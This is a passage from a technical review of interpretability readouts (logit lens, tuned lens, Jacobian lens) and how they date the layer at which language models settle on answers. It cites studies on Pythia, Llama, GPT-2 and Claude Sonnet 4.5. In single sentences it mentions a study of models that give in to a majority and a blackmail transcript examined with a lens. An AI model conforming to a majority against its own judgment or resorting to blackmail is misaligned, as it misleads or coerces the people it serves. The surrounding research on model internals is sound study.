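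The 17% figure understates the difference between first and last crossings because it excludes tokens that lose the lead and regain it. Prompt A in the table of invented ranks would count as a success, even though "Paris" first reached the top rank five layers before it settled there. The estimate also comes from one small model and encyclopedic text, so rates for factual questions or larger models could differ.

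### Early leaders of every kind

A researcher without an answer key cannot track only the correct tokens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* tracks whichever token ranks top at each layer of GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. It uses the tuned lens and Wikipedia passages cut off at random points.

Common tokens usually rank top in the early layers. The ten most frequent tokens make up 23–25% of the corpus and about a third of Pythia-6.9B's final predictions, but more than 75% of its top-ranked tokens at layer 1. Tokens outside the thousand most frequent make up 35–40% of the corpus but only about 10% of the top-ranked tokens in early layers. According to the study, early layers have gathered little context, so the best available guess is a word that is common overall.

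Most of these guesses change by the final layer. The study defines the "decision flip rate" at a given layer as the share of top-ranked tokens there that differ from the final top token. When the top token at layer 1 is one of the ten most frequent tokens, the rate is almost 80% in Pythia-6.9B, and Llama 3 8B shows a similar pattern. When it is outside the thousand most frequent, the rate is close to 100%. The rate falls at later layers.

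These figures are compatible with the 17% from Balogh's table because the two measures start from different groups. The flip rate covers every top-ranked token at one layer, while the 17% covers only tokens that match the true continuation, at whatever layer they first ranked top. Training pushes the final output towards the true continuation, so a correct top-ranked token is more likely than an arbitrary one to rank top at the final layer. Counting only correct tokens excludes most of the unstable ones. Someone who sees the top-ranked token at layer 1 without knowing the correct token should expect the top rank to change hands in later layers.

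The flip rate also misses cases where a token loses first place and later recovers it, because it compares only one layer with the final layer.

### Does the readout supply the common words?

The tuned lens could be adding the common words itself. Researchers train it to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much its reading differs from the model's final distribution. If an early cell contained no information about what comes next, the reading with the lowest average divergence would be the average of the model's final distributions, with common words at the top. The lens could learn this average from its training data and return it for every passage.

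One of the three replies in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* is that the lens doesn't exaggerate the probability of common tokens, because the average probability it gives each token closely matches the model's final average. But a lens that always returned that average would match it perfectly.

Another reply is that common words dominate only the early layers, whereas a bias from training should appear at every layer because the training objective is the same for all of them. This is also inconclusive, because a lens would need to fall back on the average only where the cells contain little information, which is most likely in the early layers.

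The retraining experiment is stronger evidence. The researchers trained a new lens for Pythia-6.9B, reducing the influence of "the" on the training objective a thousandfold, to about that of a much rarer token. "The" was still the second most frequent top-ranked token in the early layers. This suggests that its high ranking comes from the early cells themselves, though the reported experiment covers only one token in one model.

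With the logit lens, by contrast, most top-ranked tokens in the early layers are outside the thousand most frequent. The study attributes this to the logit lens failing to decode those layers, and to the rare group containing tens of thousands of tokens. The claim that a model starts with common words is therefore less certain than the finding that the tuned lens's top-ranked token usually changes after the early layers.

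### Crossings by word class and answer length

The same study measures the layer at which the model's final top-ranked token first reaches the top rank. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first reach the top at around layer 5 on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives do so closer to layer 20. At layer 10, the top-ranked token is almost twice as likely to match the final token if that token is a function word or punctuation mark.

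An early first crossing for a function word does not by itself show that the model decided on that word early. If the lens puts "the" first for most passages, "the" will have an early first crossing whenever it is also the final token, even if the early layers have computed nothing specific to that passage. Last crossings are a stricter measure, since the token has to stay on top through the middle layers. The study reports the same pattern for them, though only in plots. But a default guess would also have an early last crossing if no other token overtook it in later layers.

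For factual questions, the study uses prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in", where the expected answer, "New York City", takes three tokens. It counts only questions that the model answers correctly. The average first crossings were approximately as follows:

| Answer token | Pythia-6.9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Only token of a one-token answer | Layer 15 | Layer 20 |
| First token of a longer answer | Layer 25 | Layer 25 |

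For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the successive tokens first ranked top at around layers 27, 20 and 12. The layers where each token took the top rank for the last time followed a similar pattern. The decline is unsurprising, because "City" is easy to predict once "New York" is in the text. "City" ranking top early therefore does not show that the model selected the place at layer 12, since it had already output most of the name in earlier runs.

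The finding that longer answers need more layers for their first token than one-token answers do is less robust. It did not hold when the researchers examined wrong answers, using Gemini 2.5 to identify where each one ended. The later tokens of an answer still generally emerged at earlier layers than its first token.

### When the first crossing stays put and the last one moves

The layer where the correct token first ranks top and the layer from which it stays top can respond differently to the same change in a prompt. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (Kongmanee, 2025) used the logit lens to compare these two layers in GPT-2, on questions whose answer is in one of several supplied documents, as the position of the relevant document varied.

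The gap was wider when the relevant document was in the middle of the input than when it was at the beginning or end. According to Kongmanee, the correct token appeared about as early with the document in the middle, but took many more layers to become stable. Accuracy was also lowest then. The last crossing therefore reflected the added difficulty much more than the emergence layer did.

The evidence for this is limited. Kongmanee calls the results preliminary and plots them as averages over ten runs, without stating the layer numbers. Still, if the pattern holds, two prompts with the same emergence layer can differ considerably in how long the answer can still change.

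### Overwriting the last position

Rankings from an unmodified run cannot show whether a token that ranks top at an early layer affects the later layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* tests this by activation patching between sentiment classification, where the model answers "positive" or "negative", and MMLU, where it answers A, B, C or D. The researchers copied the vector at the last position of a sentiment prompt into the last position of an MMLU prompt, at the same layer.

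Pythia-6.9B still answered the MMLU question with one of the four letters after an early patch, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a late one.

An early patch removes everything the last position has gathered about the MMLU question, including any letter that already ranks first there. The model still outputs a letter, so the later layers must be able to recover the set of options from the other positions. An early lead at the last position therefore had not fixed the output against this patch. A late patch changes the output because the remaining layers no longer replace what it inserts. The test only distinguishes letters from sentiment words, so it does not show where the model chooses between the options.

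The study also predicted that the switch would happen at the first layer where the valid options filled the top places in the tuned lens's ranking, four for MMLU and two for sentiment. This matched the patching results in GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 2 7B. In Llama 3 8B the predicted layer was too late, because "neutral" and lower-case versions of the letters took some of the top places. So a strict criterion based on rank can also miss a change that has already happened.

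### Top tokens settle in order, even without training

The tokens in lower ranks continue to change after the top token has settled. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) extends saturation to these ranks, defining the k-th saturation layer as the layer from which the token in position k stays the same through the final layer. In one example from the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, "toy" settles in first place at layer 44, "ball" in second at layer 45, and "ribbon" in third at layer 46.

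They applied the logit lens to 60,000 tokens of news text and found that this order was typical. They measured it with a version of Kendall's τ that counts ties as disagreements and runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. The average was 0.187, and the value was positive for 67% of tokens, so the order is a tendency with many exceptions.

The analysis includes only tokens whose top-ranked candidate settled within the first 85% of the layers. This cutoff was necessary to leave enough layers for the other ranks, but it excludes late decisions. In the smaller GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues studied, only about 36% of examples would meet the same condition.

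Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model works on one rank at a time and switches to the next when a token is fixed. To test this, they chose pairs of positions with the same final token but saturation layers at least ten apart, and copied the vector from the early-settling position into the late-settling one. The top-ranked token often settled immediately at the new position if the vector came from the saturation layer or later, but almost never did if it came from an earlier layer.

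They interpret this as a switch that makes later layers keep the top-ranked token. But the shared final token already ranks first in a vector taken after saturation. The transfer might work because it carries over that ranking, perhaps with a large margin, without any separate signal.

Even in a GPT-2 XL with random weights, the top tokens tended to settle in order, up to the fourth, though the average τ was only 0.082 and τ was positive for about 49% of tokens. Because this network had learned no facts or language, its final token was not an answer to anything.

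Random addition can produce lasting leads by itself. Consider two tokens, and suppose each layer adds an independent random amount to the difference between their logits, equally likely to favour either. The difference is then a random walk. For a long walk, the arcsine law gives the probability that the lead changes for the last time within the first fraction x of the steps:

P = (2/π) arcsin √x.

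For x = ½, this is ½, so with noise alone, the token that leads halfway through keeps its lead until the end in about half of all runs. With more tokens, fewer leads last because more tokens can overtake the leader. A study still needs to account for how often a token would keep the top rank by chance, as well as how often it would reach it by chance.

Larger gaps between the top scores may explain the order of settling just as simply. Among many thousands of normally distributed random scores, the average gap between first and second place is about twice the gap between second and third, and three times the gap between third and fourth. A small update is therefore less likely to change the top token than to reorder the tokens below it. Lioubashevski and colleagues do not test this explanation, and it may not account for the stronger order in the trained model.

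Their abstract describes a process in which "the model first decides on the top ranking token". If "decides" means only that the top token stops changing (the "stable" sense), the description applies equally to the random network. If it means that the network has worked out an answer, saturation is not sufficient evidence, because the random network has no answers and also saturates.

But in a trained model, how long a token has held its rank helps predict whether it is correct. Lioubashevski and colleagues checked how often GPT-2 XL's second-ranked token was right when its top token was wrong. It was right in 32% of cases if it had settled into second place at least seven layers before the output, compared with 17% if it settled only at the last layer. Even when it settled early, the second-ranked token was usually wrong.

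## How the readout changes the layer at which the answer appears

The layer where the correct token first ranks top depends on the readout, and switching readouts can move it by many layers without changing the model's computation. This challenges the fidelity premise, that the readout shows the model's own answer at each layer. If one readout first ranks "Paris" top at layer 12 and another does so at layer 25, they can't both be identifying the layer where the model first has that answer.

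### The shared-coordinates assumption

The logit lens reads every layer in the last layer's coordinates. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that this assumes a concept has the same direction at layer ℓ as at the output. For "Paris", that direction is the "Paris" row of the unembedding.

Residual connections make the assumption partly true. The final vector is the sum of h_ℓ and all later updates, so any component along the "Paris" row at layer 20 is still in the sum at layer 48 unless a later layer cancels it. Apart from the effect of normalisation, the lens therefore measures the current vector's direct contribution to the final logits.

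The thought experiment in *interpreting GPT*, in which a model rotates its vectors between layers, shows what can go wrong. Suppose each vector has two entries, the unembedding row for token A is (1, 0), and the row for token B is (0, 1). The state at the second-to-last layer is (0.2, 0.9), and the last layer rotates every vector a quarter turn clockwise, from (x, y) to (y, −x).

| State | Score of A | Score of B | Top token |
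|---|---|---|---|
| Before the last layer: (0.2, 0.9) | 0.2 | 0.9 | B |
| After the last layer: (0.9, −0.2) | 0.9 | −0.2 | A |

The logit lens ranks B top at the earlier state and A top at the later one. A readout that applies the quarter turn before the unembedding gets (0.9, −0.2) from the earlier state, so it already ranks A top there.

To make this turn, a residual layer must add (0.7, −1.1), which is about 1.4 times as long as the state itself. This supports nostalgebraist's argument that a residual network can keep the same coordinates more easily than change them. The argument from weight penalties is weaker, because these penalties favour many small changes over one large one, and a rotation can also happen in small steps. Ten turns of nine degrees produce the same quarter turn, and each needs an update only 16% as long as the state. The logit lens would rank B first for the first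 three steps and A from the fourth step on. On a plot this would look like a gradual revision of the answer, although each step only turned the coordinates.

Real models seem to drift in this way. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose and colleagues compared the vectors at different layers of Pythia 12B by their covariances, which measure how the entries vary together across many texts. Two entries with extreme values appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison. Without them, the covariances become steadily less similar the farther apart the layers are. In many models, they also change sharply at the last layer.

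The drift matters more in some models than in others. The logit lens gives sensible predictions for GPT-2, but it produces nothing interpretable for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, and it also works poorly on BLOOM and the smallest OPT model.

### What the final stage adds to the reading

Even if all layers used the same coordinates, the normalisation and unembedding would affect the layer at which the answer appears. In a two-token vocabulary, logits of 4 and 2 give the leading token a probability of 0.88. If the normalisation divides both logits by 4, the order stays the same but that probability falls to 0.62. The first layer where the answer reaches a probability of 0.8 may therefore differ from the first layer where it ranks top.

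The learned parts of the normalisation can also change the order. Suppose A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.5 after the division. If the learned gains are 0.5 for the first entry and 1 for the second, A drops to 0.3, below B's 0.5. The LayerNorm in GPT-2 also adds a learned bias to each entry, and a bias of 0.2 on the second entry would put B ahead by 0.7 to 0.6 even without the gains. The model normally applies these gains and biases only to the last layer's vectors, so training doesn't fit them to layer 20. The plots in *interpreting GPT* leave them out, so software that applies the whole final stage may rank some tokens differently.

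The lens can also favour certain tokens on every prompt. Belrose and colleagues call a readout unbiased if each token's average probability over a large body of text is the same at layer ℓ as at the output. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two sets of averages was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The same measure gave 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small Pythia model and one about 75 times its size.

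*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* concludes that we can't interpret the sequence of logit lens readings as a belief that responds to evidence. A rational agent's beliefs should not move in a predictable direction, but the readings are biased, so anyone who knew the bias could bet against them and profit on average. This argument applies only to the readings, because the model could store a good guess in a form that the lens distorts.

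An image experiment shows how such a bias can put the wrong word ahead. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), an adapter passes image patches to a language model, and the researchers check whether "dog" or "cat" scores higher at each patch. On photographs of cats with no dog present, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" on the cat's patches until about layer 45. A researcher who looked only at photographs of dogs would have seen the correct word lead in early layers because of this bias. The test used only six images of each animal, but it includes the necessary check of how often the word leads when it is wrong.

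Sharing one matrix between the embedding and the unembedding can favour the input token. Before layer 1, the vector at a position is essentially the input token's row of that matrix, e. The token's logit is then e · e, the squared length of the row, and no other row of the same length can give a larger product with e. If the correct next word repeats the current one, as in "very very", the lens can rank it first before any layer has run.

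The input token's advantage lasts longer in some models than in others. In GPT-2, which uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, nostalgebraist found that the input token usually falls to a rank in the hundreds or thousands soon after the first layer, although a rare word such as "plasma" stays much higher. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, Belrose and colleagues found that the top-ranked token was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

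Sharing one matrix between the embedding and the unembedding also affects the early layers. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, found that a shared matrix is closer to the unembedding than to the embedding of a comparable model with separate matrices. They attribute this to the learning signal from the output, which dominates early in training, and report that the early layers then contribute less effectively to the residual stream. Emergence layers may therefore not be directly comparable between models with and without a shared matrix.

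### Similar vectors, different top tokens

The final stage can also turn small differences between vectors into large differences between predictions. Take the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), with unembedding rows (0, 5, 0) for A and (0, 0, 5) for B. The vectors point in almost the same direction (cosine similarity 0.99). But if we ignore normalisation, the first gives A a probability of 0.993 and the second gives B the same probability, because both rows multiply the large shared entry by zero.

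In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) compared the vectors for a word, such as "bank", in two sentences that use it in different senses. In GPT-2 Small, the average cosine distance between the vectors fell from 0.215 in the middle layers to 0.167 in the late layers, while the KL divergence between the predictions rose from 10.7 to 16.5. In Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B, the vectors also grew more alike as the predictions grew further apart.

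The remaining differences still affected the model's predictions. When Scott and colleagues swapped the late-layer vectors between the two sentences of a pair, about 95% of the top ten predictions matched those of the sentence the vector came from.

These results have two limitations. The intermediate predictions come from the logit lens, so divergence may rise partly because the lens becomes more accurate with depth. Also, one example pair for the swaps is "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". Both sentences are the same up to "bank", so the vectors there are identical and swapping them can't change anything. The effects must come from other positions or other pairs.

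The arithmetic alone implies that a readout with slightly wrong coordinates can rank the wrong token first, and that a change in the top-ranked token may involve only a small part of the vector.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens tries to correct for these problems by training. For each layer, Belrose and colleagues fit a matrix A_ℓ and a constant vector b_ℓ, and apply them before the model's own final stage:

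TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The matrix can undo a rotation. The constant represents what the skipped layers add on average, which the logit lens sets to zero. In the two-entry example, the ideal matrix is the quarter turn and the ideal constant is zero.

During training, the model's own weights stay fixed. A_ℓ starts as the identity matrix, and 250 training steps adjust it and b_ℓ to minimise

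average of KL(final distribution ‖ tuned-lens distribution at ℓ).

The training target is the model's final distribution, even when that distribution predicts the text poorly. For a model the size of the largest GPT-2, each matrix has about 2.6 million entries, while a new unembedding would have 80 million.

The tuned lens predicts text better than the logit lens at every layer and has much less bias. It also gives plausible readings for GPT-Neo-2.7B well before layer 21. A matrix fitted to one layer usually works almost as well on neighbouring layers, and performance drops more where the layers' covariances differ more, as we would expect if the lens were correcting for gradual drift.

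The tuned lens might predict better but still rely on features that the model ignores, so Belrose and colleagues tested this causally. They found the directions whose removal changed the lens's output most, then removed the same directions from the model's own vectors. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model.

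The other check tested whether changing a vector has similar effects on the lens's distribution and the model's. The researchers replaced the vector's values along its ten most influential directions with values from a different text, then compared the resulting changes in the two distributions. In Pythia 160M, the changes were more similar at later layers, and somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

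### Could the trained map supply the answer?

*Agentic Large Language Models* concludes from tuned-lens readings that factual information often emerges much earlier than the logit lens suggests. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that one circuit becomes visible six layers earlier with the tuned lens. In the middle layers, decoding accuracy rose from 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36 when a learned map replaced the raw unembedding. The paper attributes the gain to rotated coordinates.

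Another explanation is that the tuned lens has learned to predict the answer before the model retrieves it. Suppose the hidden state at layer 10 encodes "France" and the fact that the prompt asks for a capital, and the model retrieves "Paris" only at layer 25. If "France" at layer 10 often occurs with "Paris" at the output, training the lens can produce a map that sends the "France" direction to the unembedding row for "Paris". The lens would then rank "Paris" first at layer 10.

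A matrix can do this. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) cites earlier research that derived linear maps for particular relations, such as one for "plays instrument" that maps "Miles Davis" to "trumpet". The quarter turn is ambiguous for the same reason. If the earlier layer's (0, 1) is just another way of writing A, the last layer changes coordinates. If (0, 1) means "France" and (1, 0) means "Paris" at both layers, the same arithmetic retrieves the capital.

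Belrose and colleagues reply that their training objective does not reward the lens for learning anything beyond what the model has learned. This rules out a lens that adds geographical facts the model lacks, but the lens could still predict the model's answer before the model has computed it, because the target distribution already includes the work of all the later layers.

Oliver's Notes, a personal website, makes a related reply, arguing that an affine map can realign a prediction but cannot create one that the layer lacks. That is correct if "lacks" means that the layer contains no information about the answer. But a cell that encodes only "France" contains information about the capital, since France has only one. The prompt's embeddings also contain this information, so this sense of "contains" can't distinguish layer 10 from layer 0.

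The causal checks also can't show whether the model has retrieved the answer by layer 10. Removing "France" at that layer would change both the lens's reading and the model's output, and replacing it with "Italy" would change both from "Paris" to "Rome". Both results would occur even if the lens itself were retrieving the capital from the country, so the checks show only that the lens uses information that the model also uses.

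Gurnee and colleagues found direct signs of anticipation in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On prompts with a known intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to show the final output from early layers onward instead of the intermediate step. For instance, at a point in a poem where the next token was a line break, the lens mostly showed whitespace.

They also examined the tuned lens's matrix and its constant b_ℓ separately. Over roughly the first third of the layers, the matrix was close to the identity, and removing the constant made the lens's readings almost the same as the logit lens's. The tuned lens's advantage at these depths therefore came from the constant, which is the same for every prompt. This would also fit the common words that the tuned lens favours in early layers. The input still passes through the near-identity matrix, so Gurnee and colleagues go a little too far in inferring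 that the lens ignores it at these depths. The matrix may contribute more in other models and at later layers.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, also applies one matrix per layer, but derives it from the model's own response to small changes and not from how well it predicts the output. For a cell at layer ℓ and position t, the Jacobian is the table of derivatives that gives the effect of a tiny change in each entry on each entry of a final-layer vector. Gurnee and colleagues average this table over a thousand text sequences, over positions t, and over the same and all later positions t′:

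J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t) ], with t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

When J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. In the quarter-turn example, J_ℓ is the quarter turn, so the J-lens puts A at the top of its ranking before the last layer.

The J-lens differs from the tuned lens when two features always occur together. Suppose an entry x drives the answer, and an entry z always equals x in ordinary text, but the later layers and the unembedding don't use z. A tuned lens predicts equally well from x, from z or from a mixture. The J-lens gives z no weight, because changing z doesn't affect any token's score.

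However, averaging can make the J-lens miss an answer that the state fully determines on each prompt. Suppose the last layer turns the vector (x, y) 90° clockwise on half of all prompts and 90° anticlockwise on the other half. The average of (y, −x) and (−y, x) is (0, 0), so the J-lens cannot rank the tokens. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a later variant, the J++-lens, which keeps the formula but estimates the matrix J_ℓ differently.

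In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens and the logit lens agree closely in the last several layers but differ in earlier ones. Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of depth. Between about layers 38 and 58, the J-lens often picks up concepts that the logit lens misses, and from about layer 62 the two converge. In tests on six kinds of prompt, the J-lens recovered known intermediate concepts more reliably than either of the other lenses, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of the six kinds.

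The J-lens readings are mostly noise over roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the average Jacobian fails at this distance from the output.

One of their experiments suggests that something does change in the model around layer 38. They replaced the embedding of a country name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and measured, without any lens, how close the resulting vector was to each country's own. In early layers, its position varied smoothly with the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country's vector or the other's and switched abruptly between them as the mixture changed. The experiment tests how the model resolves an input word, so it doesn't show at which layer the model decides its answer to a question.

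The J-lens average also includes effects on later positions, so a token can rank top without being the model's guess for the next token. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence that contains "crookedly". Partway through that word, the readings went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven". They switched to "edly", the token the model produced next, only in the final layers. Readings generally switch to the next token after about layer 92.

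The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a strength, and Barez and colleagues describe the J-lens as meant to show what the model is computing, not what it will predict. But this complicates using it to date a decision. If "Paris" ranks first at layer 50, the activation there tends to make the model say "Paris" at some point, through its effect on later layers. The J-lens therefore also includes the effect of later layers, though it estimates that effect from the model's average response.

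The answer doesn't always appear at an earlier layer with the J-lens than with the logit lens. In the image experiment described above, the J-lens readout distinguished dog patches from cat patches starting at the first layer, while the logit lens was unreliable before about layer 50. But when *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* repeated the test on three Qwen models, the J-lens showed no comparable early signal, and the logit lens gave the stronger reading in the late layers.

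### One answer, many tokens

An answer usually has several surface forms, although so far we have treated it as one token. A multiple-choice answer can appear as "b" or "B", with or without a leading space, and a city's name can appear in another language. Suppose two spellings of "Paris" have probabilities of 0.25 and 0.2, and "the" has 0.3. Then "the" is the top-ranked token, even though the two spellings of "Paris" have a total probability of 0.45.

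When more than one token could count as the answer, researchers have to choose a rule for scoring them. *Silent Dissent* (2026), which studies models that give in to a majority, takes the first token of each content word in a name and uses whichever ranks best. Under a rule like this, the emergence layer is the first layer at which any accepted token reaches the required rank, so accepting more tokens can make it earlier but never later.

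Answers that take several tokens are also a problem, because a lens ranks single tokens. In a transcript about blackmail, the J-lens showed "black". Gurnee and colleagues built a variant that recovers the whole word "blackmail". For each word in a fixed list, they averaged the model's vectors from just before the word was due to appear. Like the tuned lens, this variant sometimes skips ahead to the answer.

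Counting translations of the answer as correct can shift the layer at which it first ranks top by dozens of layers. In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama 2, whose training text was almost 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. When prompted to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese, the model ranks the English "flower" first at intermediate layers and the correct answer, 花, first at the final layer.

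In the 80-layer version, neither word had a noticeable average probability over the first 40 layers. English then dominated from layer 41 to 70, and Chinese from layer 71 to 80. The answer therefore becomes readable around the middle of the network if "flower" counts, but takes the lead about 30 layers later if only the Chinese word does.

Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers encode a concept that belongs to no language but lies closer to English words because of the training text. They don't conclude that the model answers in English and then translates. They measured how much of each vector lies along directions that affect token scores, relative to the same measure for a typical token's own row. This ratio stayed at around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to about 30%, so most of the vector had no effect on the lens's scores while English words scored highest.

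They also declined to use the tuned lens, because it is trained to match the model's output. When the logit lens reads an intermediate state as "flower" but the model outputs 花, the tuned lens would learn to read that state as 花. This would hide the mismatch between the logit lens's reading and the output, which is the effect they were looking for.

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) also found that readings close to English come first for meaningful words in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. Steering the models by adding vectors to their internal states worked better when the vectors were computed from English text than from text in the prompt's language. In a multilingual example from Gurnee and colleagues, both the logit lens and the J-lens showed the English words "opposite" and then "big" or "large" before the non-English answer. The English stage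 is therefore probably not produced by the logit lens alone. It remains unclear whether this stage is English or a concept represented in a way that is closer to English, because any readout that ranks tokens has to express a concept as a word.

### What disagreement means for the fidelity premise

Suppose the tuned lens first ranks "Paris" top at layer 12, and the logit lens first does so at layer 25. The tuned lens result is evidence that an affine map can predict the output from the cell at layer 12. The logit lens result is evidence that the cell itself points towards "Paris" in the output's coordinates at layer 25. Both claims can be true, and neither is about what the model believes.

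Between those layers, the network may have converted an existing answer into output coordinates, or it may have computed the answer. The readings alone don't distinguish these possibilities. A lens that came closer to the final output wouldn't distinguish them either, because the perfect lens by that standard is the rest of the network, which gives the final answer from layer 0 onwards.

Agreement between readouts is stronger evidence than a single readout, but only away from the end of the network. The logit lens and the J-lens are identical at the last layer, so *Silent Dissent* leaves that layer out of its comparisons. In the early layers of Sonnet 4.5, the three lenses almost never ranked the same token first.

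If "decided" means "emitted on stopping", two readouts can give different answers at the same layer without contradiction, because each defines its own shortened model. A network that stops at layer 12 outputs "Paris" if it applies the tuned lens and something else if it applies the logit lens. A claim about the full model would also need the use premise.

The order in which prompts' answers settle may depend less on the lens than the layer numbers do, so that an answer that settles early under one lens also settles early under another. Belrose and colleagues provide a test of this. For Pythia 12B, they correlated each question's saturation layer under each lens with how late in training the model's answer to that question became fixed.

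On a set of easy science questions, the correlations were similar, at 0.58 for the tuned lens and 0.50 for the logit lens. On a task that asks whether two questions are duplicates, they were 0.59 for the tuned lens and −0.34 for the logit lens. Given these values, the layers from the two lenses can have a rank correlation of at most about 0.56 on that task. The lens therefore affects which answer settles first for some pairs of prompts.

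## Evidence that answers settle before the last layer

The layer number depends on the readout, but a researcher can fix one readout and measure how often the leading answer changes after a given depth. In some models, it rarely changes. Systems that stop early or run with fewer layers can also keep most of their accuracy on some tasks. These results are the best evidence that a model decides its answer before the last layer.

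### One layer for four sets of questions

In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Aravindan and Kejriwal applied the logit lens to four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They took 100 questions from each of four datasets: CommonsenseQA, SuperGPQA, QASC (questions that require combining several facts) and MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions in many subjects). Each question had four options, and they prompted the models to answer with only the letter.

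In Qwen3-4B, the average rank of the model's eventual answer improved most at layer 25 of 36 on all four datasets. In Mistral-7B, the largest improvement came at layer 20 of 32, also on all four. On three of the datasets, it came at layer 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 32 of 40 in Granite-3.3-2B. On SuperGPQA, it came later in both models.

The clearest case is Qwen on CommonsenseQA. At layer 24, the eventual answer had an average rank of 2.42, close to the 2.5 that a random order would give. At layer 25, its average rank was 1.01, which means it ranked first in 99 of the 100 questions and second in one. On each of Qwen's other three datasets, the average at layer 25 was at most 1.09, so the eventual answer ranked first in at least 91 of 100 questions, compared with about 25 for a random order.

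The layer also stayed largely the same when the model or the task changed. Aravindan and Kejriwal fine-tuned Qwen and Llama on 8,000 to 10,000 further questions per dataset, and the layer didn't change in seven of eight comparisons. In the eighth, Llama on SuperGPQA, it moved from 23 to 18, which is Llama's layer on the other datasets. On QASC, the layer was the same with three, four or five answer options. When Qwen wrote out solutions to math word problems, its top token also tended to settle around layer 25, although the pattern was less clear.

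This pattern is too regular to be explained by chance. If Qwen stopped at layer 25 and output the highest-ranked letter, it would give almost the same answers as the full model. In the "emitted on stopping" sense, Qwen has therefore decided nearly all of these questions with 11 layers left.

### How much changes at that layer

Other pairings of model and dataset look different:

| Model and dataset | Layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy | Average rank of eventual answer, before and at the layer |
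|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, CommonsenseQA | 25 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 2.42, 1.01 |
| Llama, MMLU-Pro | 18 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 2.72, 1.97 |
| Llama, SuperGPQA | 23 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 2.11, 1.58 |
| Granite, SuperGPQA | 33 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 2.12, 1.74 |

Every curve has a steepest step, so the method would identify a layer even if the answer emerged gradually. The curve must also end at 1, because Aravindan and Kejriwal group the options by their final rank. The share of the remaining distance to rank 1 that the model covers in one step is more informative. Qwen covers 1.41 of the remaining 1.42 ranks (99%) on CommonsenseQA, while Llama covers 0.75 of 1.72 (44%) on MMLU-Pro.

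Llama's average rank of 1.97 means that the eventual answer was not yet ranked first in at least a third of the questions, even if it ranked last in all of those. Its accuracy then rose by another 14 points. On SuperGPQA, Llama's score dropped after layer 23, so stopping there would have improved its score on that sample.

The fine-tuning results also show that later layers affect accuracy. Fine-tuning improved Llama's final accuracy on all four datasets, but its accuracy after the "hard decision" layer fell on three of them. On CommonsenseQA, for example, accuracy after that layer fell from 0.63 to 0.60, while final accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.86. In Qwen, most of the improvement on MMLU-Pro and QASC was already present after layer 25. So even when the decision layer has the same number before and after fine-tuning, the layers above it can contribute quite differently.

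The option labels also affect how much of the accuracy gain occurs at the layer. On QASC with letters, Qwen's accuracy went from 0.31 before the layer to 0.70 after it and 0.72 at the end. With Roman numerals it went from 0.27 to 0.57 and then to 0.77, so 20 of the 50 points came later. Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that this is because training data contains more multiple-choice questions with letters or Arabic numerals. The model may also have picked the right option earlier, with the jump occurring where this choice becomes readable as a label. The lens ranks only the labels against one another, so it would not detect an earlier choice in some other form.

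A flat average after layer 25 could also hide questions where the answer loses the top rank, if the answer gains it on other questions at the same time. Little of this could happen in Qwen between layer 25 and the output, but a lot could in Llama.

Two details in the paper also need care. With r_ℓ for the eventual answer's average rank at layer ℓ, the printed definition of the layer is

layer = arg max over ℓ of [ r_ℓ − r_(ℓ−1) ].

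This formula selects the layer where the average rank number increases most, which is where the rank worsens most, since rank 1 is the best. If the averages were 2.4, 2.6, 2.5, 1.1 and 1.0, it would select the second layer. The text instead describes the largest decrease, which would be at the fourth layer, and the reported figures fit the text. The sign in the formula is presumably a misprint.

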